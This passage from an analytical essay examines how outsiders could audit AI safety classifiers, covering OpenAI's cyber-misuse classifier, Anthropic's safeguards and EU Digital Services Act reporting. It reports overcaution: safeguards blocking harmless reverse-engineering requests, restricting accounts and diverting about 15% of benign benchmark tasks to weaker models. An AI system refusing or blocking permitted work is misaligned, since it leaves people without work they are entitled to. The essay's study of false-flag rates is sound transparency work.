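In the last row, prevalence has to rise sixfold to double the flags, because most of the original flags were false and additional fakes don't increase the number of false flags. An independent prevalence study would easily detect such an increase. The causes can also occur together. For example, an operator that faces a real surge in fakes may well lower its threshold at the same time.

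A recent case involves AI coding tools. In October 2026, *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) reported that software people had taken apart and modified with AI was going viral. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how, three weeks later, users trying to revive abandoned gadgets or remove ads from their televisions began to run into safety checks. OpenAI restricted or banned some of their accounts. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that the company doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding tool.

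If Gogineni is right, these flags were errors under the company's own rule, and the likely cause was an influx of harmless users whose requests resembled hacking. Koebler blames policy changes that protect device makers. Checking whether requests that are now blocked used to go through would help test this. An influx of users alone wouldn't explain such a change, because a classifier should treat identical requests the same way however many people send them. But OpenAI also acts on suspicious activity that builds up in an account, so an unchanged rule could eventually catch a regular user. A dated list of rule and threshold changes would help decide between these explanations. The evidence here consists of individual reports, with no count of how many people the companies blocked.

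Outsiders can run the fixed-set test on any classifier open to the public. They could send the same few hundred harmless requests every month, from an account they use for nothing else, and record how many trigger a safeguard.

### What operators would have to publish

An outside auditor needs five things from an operator. The table compares them with what platforms must report under the EU's Digital Services Act and what OpenAI has published about its classifier for cyber misuse.

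| Information | Why it matters | Digital Services Act reports | OpenAI's cyber classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size | Turns a count into a rate | Users, but not posts screened | Not published |
| Flags, by unit | Gives the flag volume | Items removed and accounts closed | Not published |
| Threshold changes, with dates | Explains jumps | No separate field | Not published |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Gives a lower limit on false flags | Complaints and reversals | A way to appeal, but no count |
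| Error rates | Separates correct flags from false ones | "Accuracy", without a fixed meaning | None for live traffic |

The Digital Services Act's reporting rules cover flag volume well. Common templates have applied since July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes figures for each type of content, country and month, along with the share of decisions that involved automation. Readers can use the monthly figures to see when a jump began.

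An auditor can't calculate a flag rate without the number of posts screened. If a study finds that 0.5% of posts break a rule and a platform removes 20,000, that could be far too many or far too few. The template, set out in eToro's *Transparency reports 9 statements* (2025), also leaves much of the explanation to the platform, because the detection method and the description of automated tools are both free text. A platform could mention a threshold change there, but no field is specifically for that.

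The accuracy figure is less useful than it sounds. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't specify which data to measure it on or who decides what is correct. They add that accuracy in its literal sense, the share of all decisions that are right, is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other. The social network's original classifier judges 983,000 of a million accounts correctly, an accuracy of 98.3%, although 80% of its flags are wrong. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%.

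Appeals figures have a different problem. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that platforms often report moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate, unlinked totals, so a reader who learns that a platform reversed 5,000 decisions may not be able to tell how many a classifier had made. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), which tests the consistency of Instagram's data, recommends evaluating a platform's processes together instead of one at a time. This can expose contradictions, but it can't supply an unpublished denominator.

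### OpenAI's cyber-misuse classifier

OpenAI introduced this safeguard in February 2026 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and that people doing legitimate security work might be affected while the company adjusts them. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expected "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected. The system sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and users could regain access by verifying their identity.

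OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to stronger models. In *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, it again expects "only a small portion of traffic" to be affected and mentions "defined thresholds" without disclosing them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it expected the new model's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. None of these documents contains a flag rate, a false positive rate or a count of appeals.

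OpenAI published some error rates with GPT-5.3-Codex, but they measure whether the model produced forbidden output on deliberately difficult tests, and the company warns that they don't represent average traffic. The rates can't be used to estimate how often the cyber classifier flags a harmless request.

Even if the expectation was correct, "a very small portion of traffic" does not specify the unit. For example, a company's 500 employees might share one API organisation without separate user identifiers. If ten suspicious requests from one employee exceed OpenAI's threshold, all 500 can temporarily lose access to the model. An auditor could count this as ten requests, one organisation or 500 people.

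A classifier can flag a small share of requests and still flag far more than the number of real misuse attempts. Suppose OpenAI flagged 0.1% of requests, and 0.001% were real attempts at misuse. At least 99% of the flags would then be false. For half of the flags to be right, at least 0.05% of requests would have to be misuse. The 0.1% and 0.001% rates are invented, and there is no independent estimate of the share of requests that are real attempts at misuse.

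Anthropic has disclosed somewhat more about its own safeguards, including the figure of less than 5% of sessions. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this average is of little use to users whose requests are the kind that trigger the classifier. For a later version of the model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave only a relative figure. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes the company as saying that users of Claude Code, its coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Kelly also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but the quoted figure covers all interventions, including correct ones.

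Outsiders can sometimes work out a flag rate from other figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks the model answered itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to a weaker model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a plain average over tasks, the diverted share is (22.8 − 22.0)/(22.8 − 17.6), or about 15%. Nobody was attempting an attack, so this is a negative control for misuse. Some of the diversions may still have been correct under Anthropic's deliberately broad rules, and benchmark tasks aren't typical of ordinary sessions.

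Developers could do something similar for OpenAI's classifier, because the API returns a specific error code when it blocks a request for cybersecurity reasons. A few hundred developers could pool a month of logs, count the blocked requests and read them to see how many were harmless. They would have to join before the month began, because otherwise people who had already lost access would be the most eager to take part.
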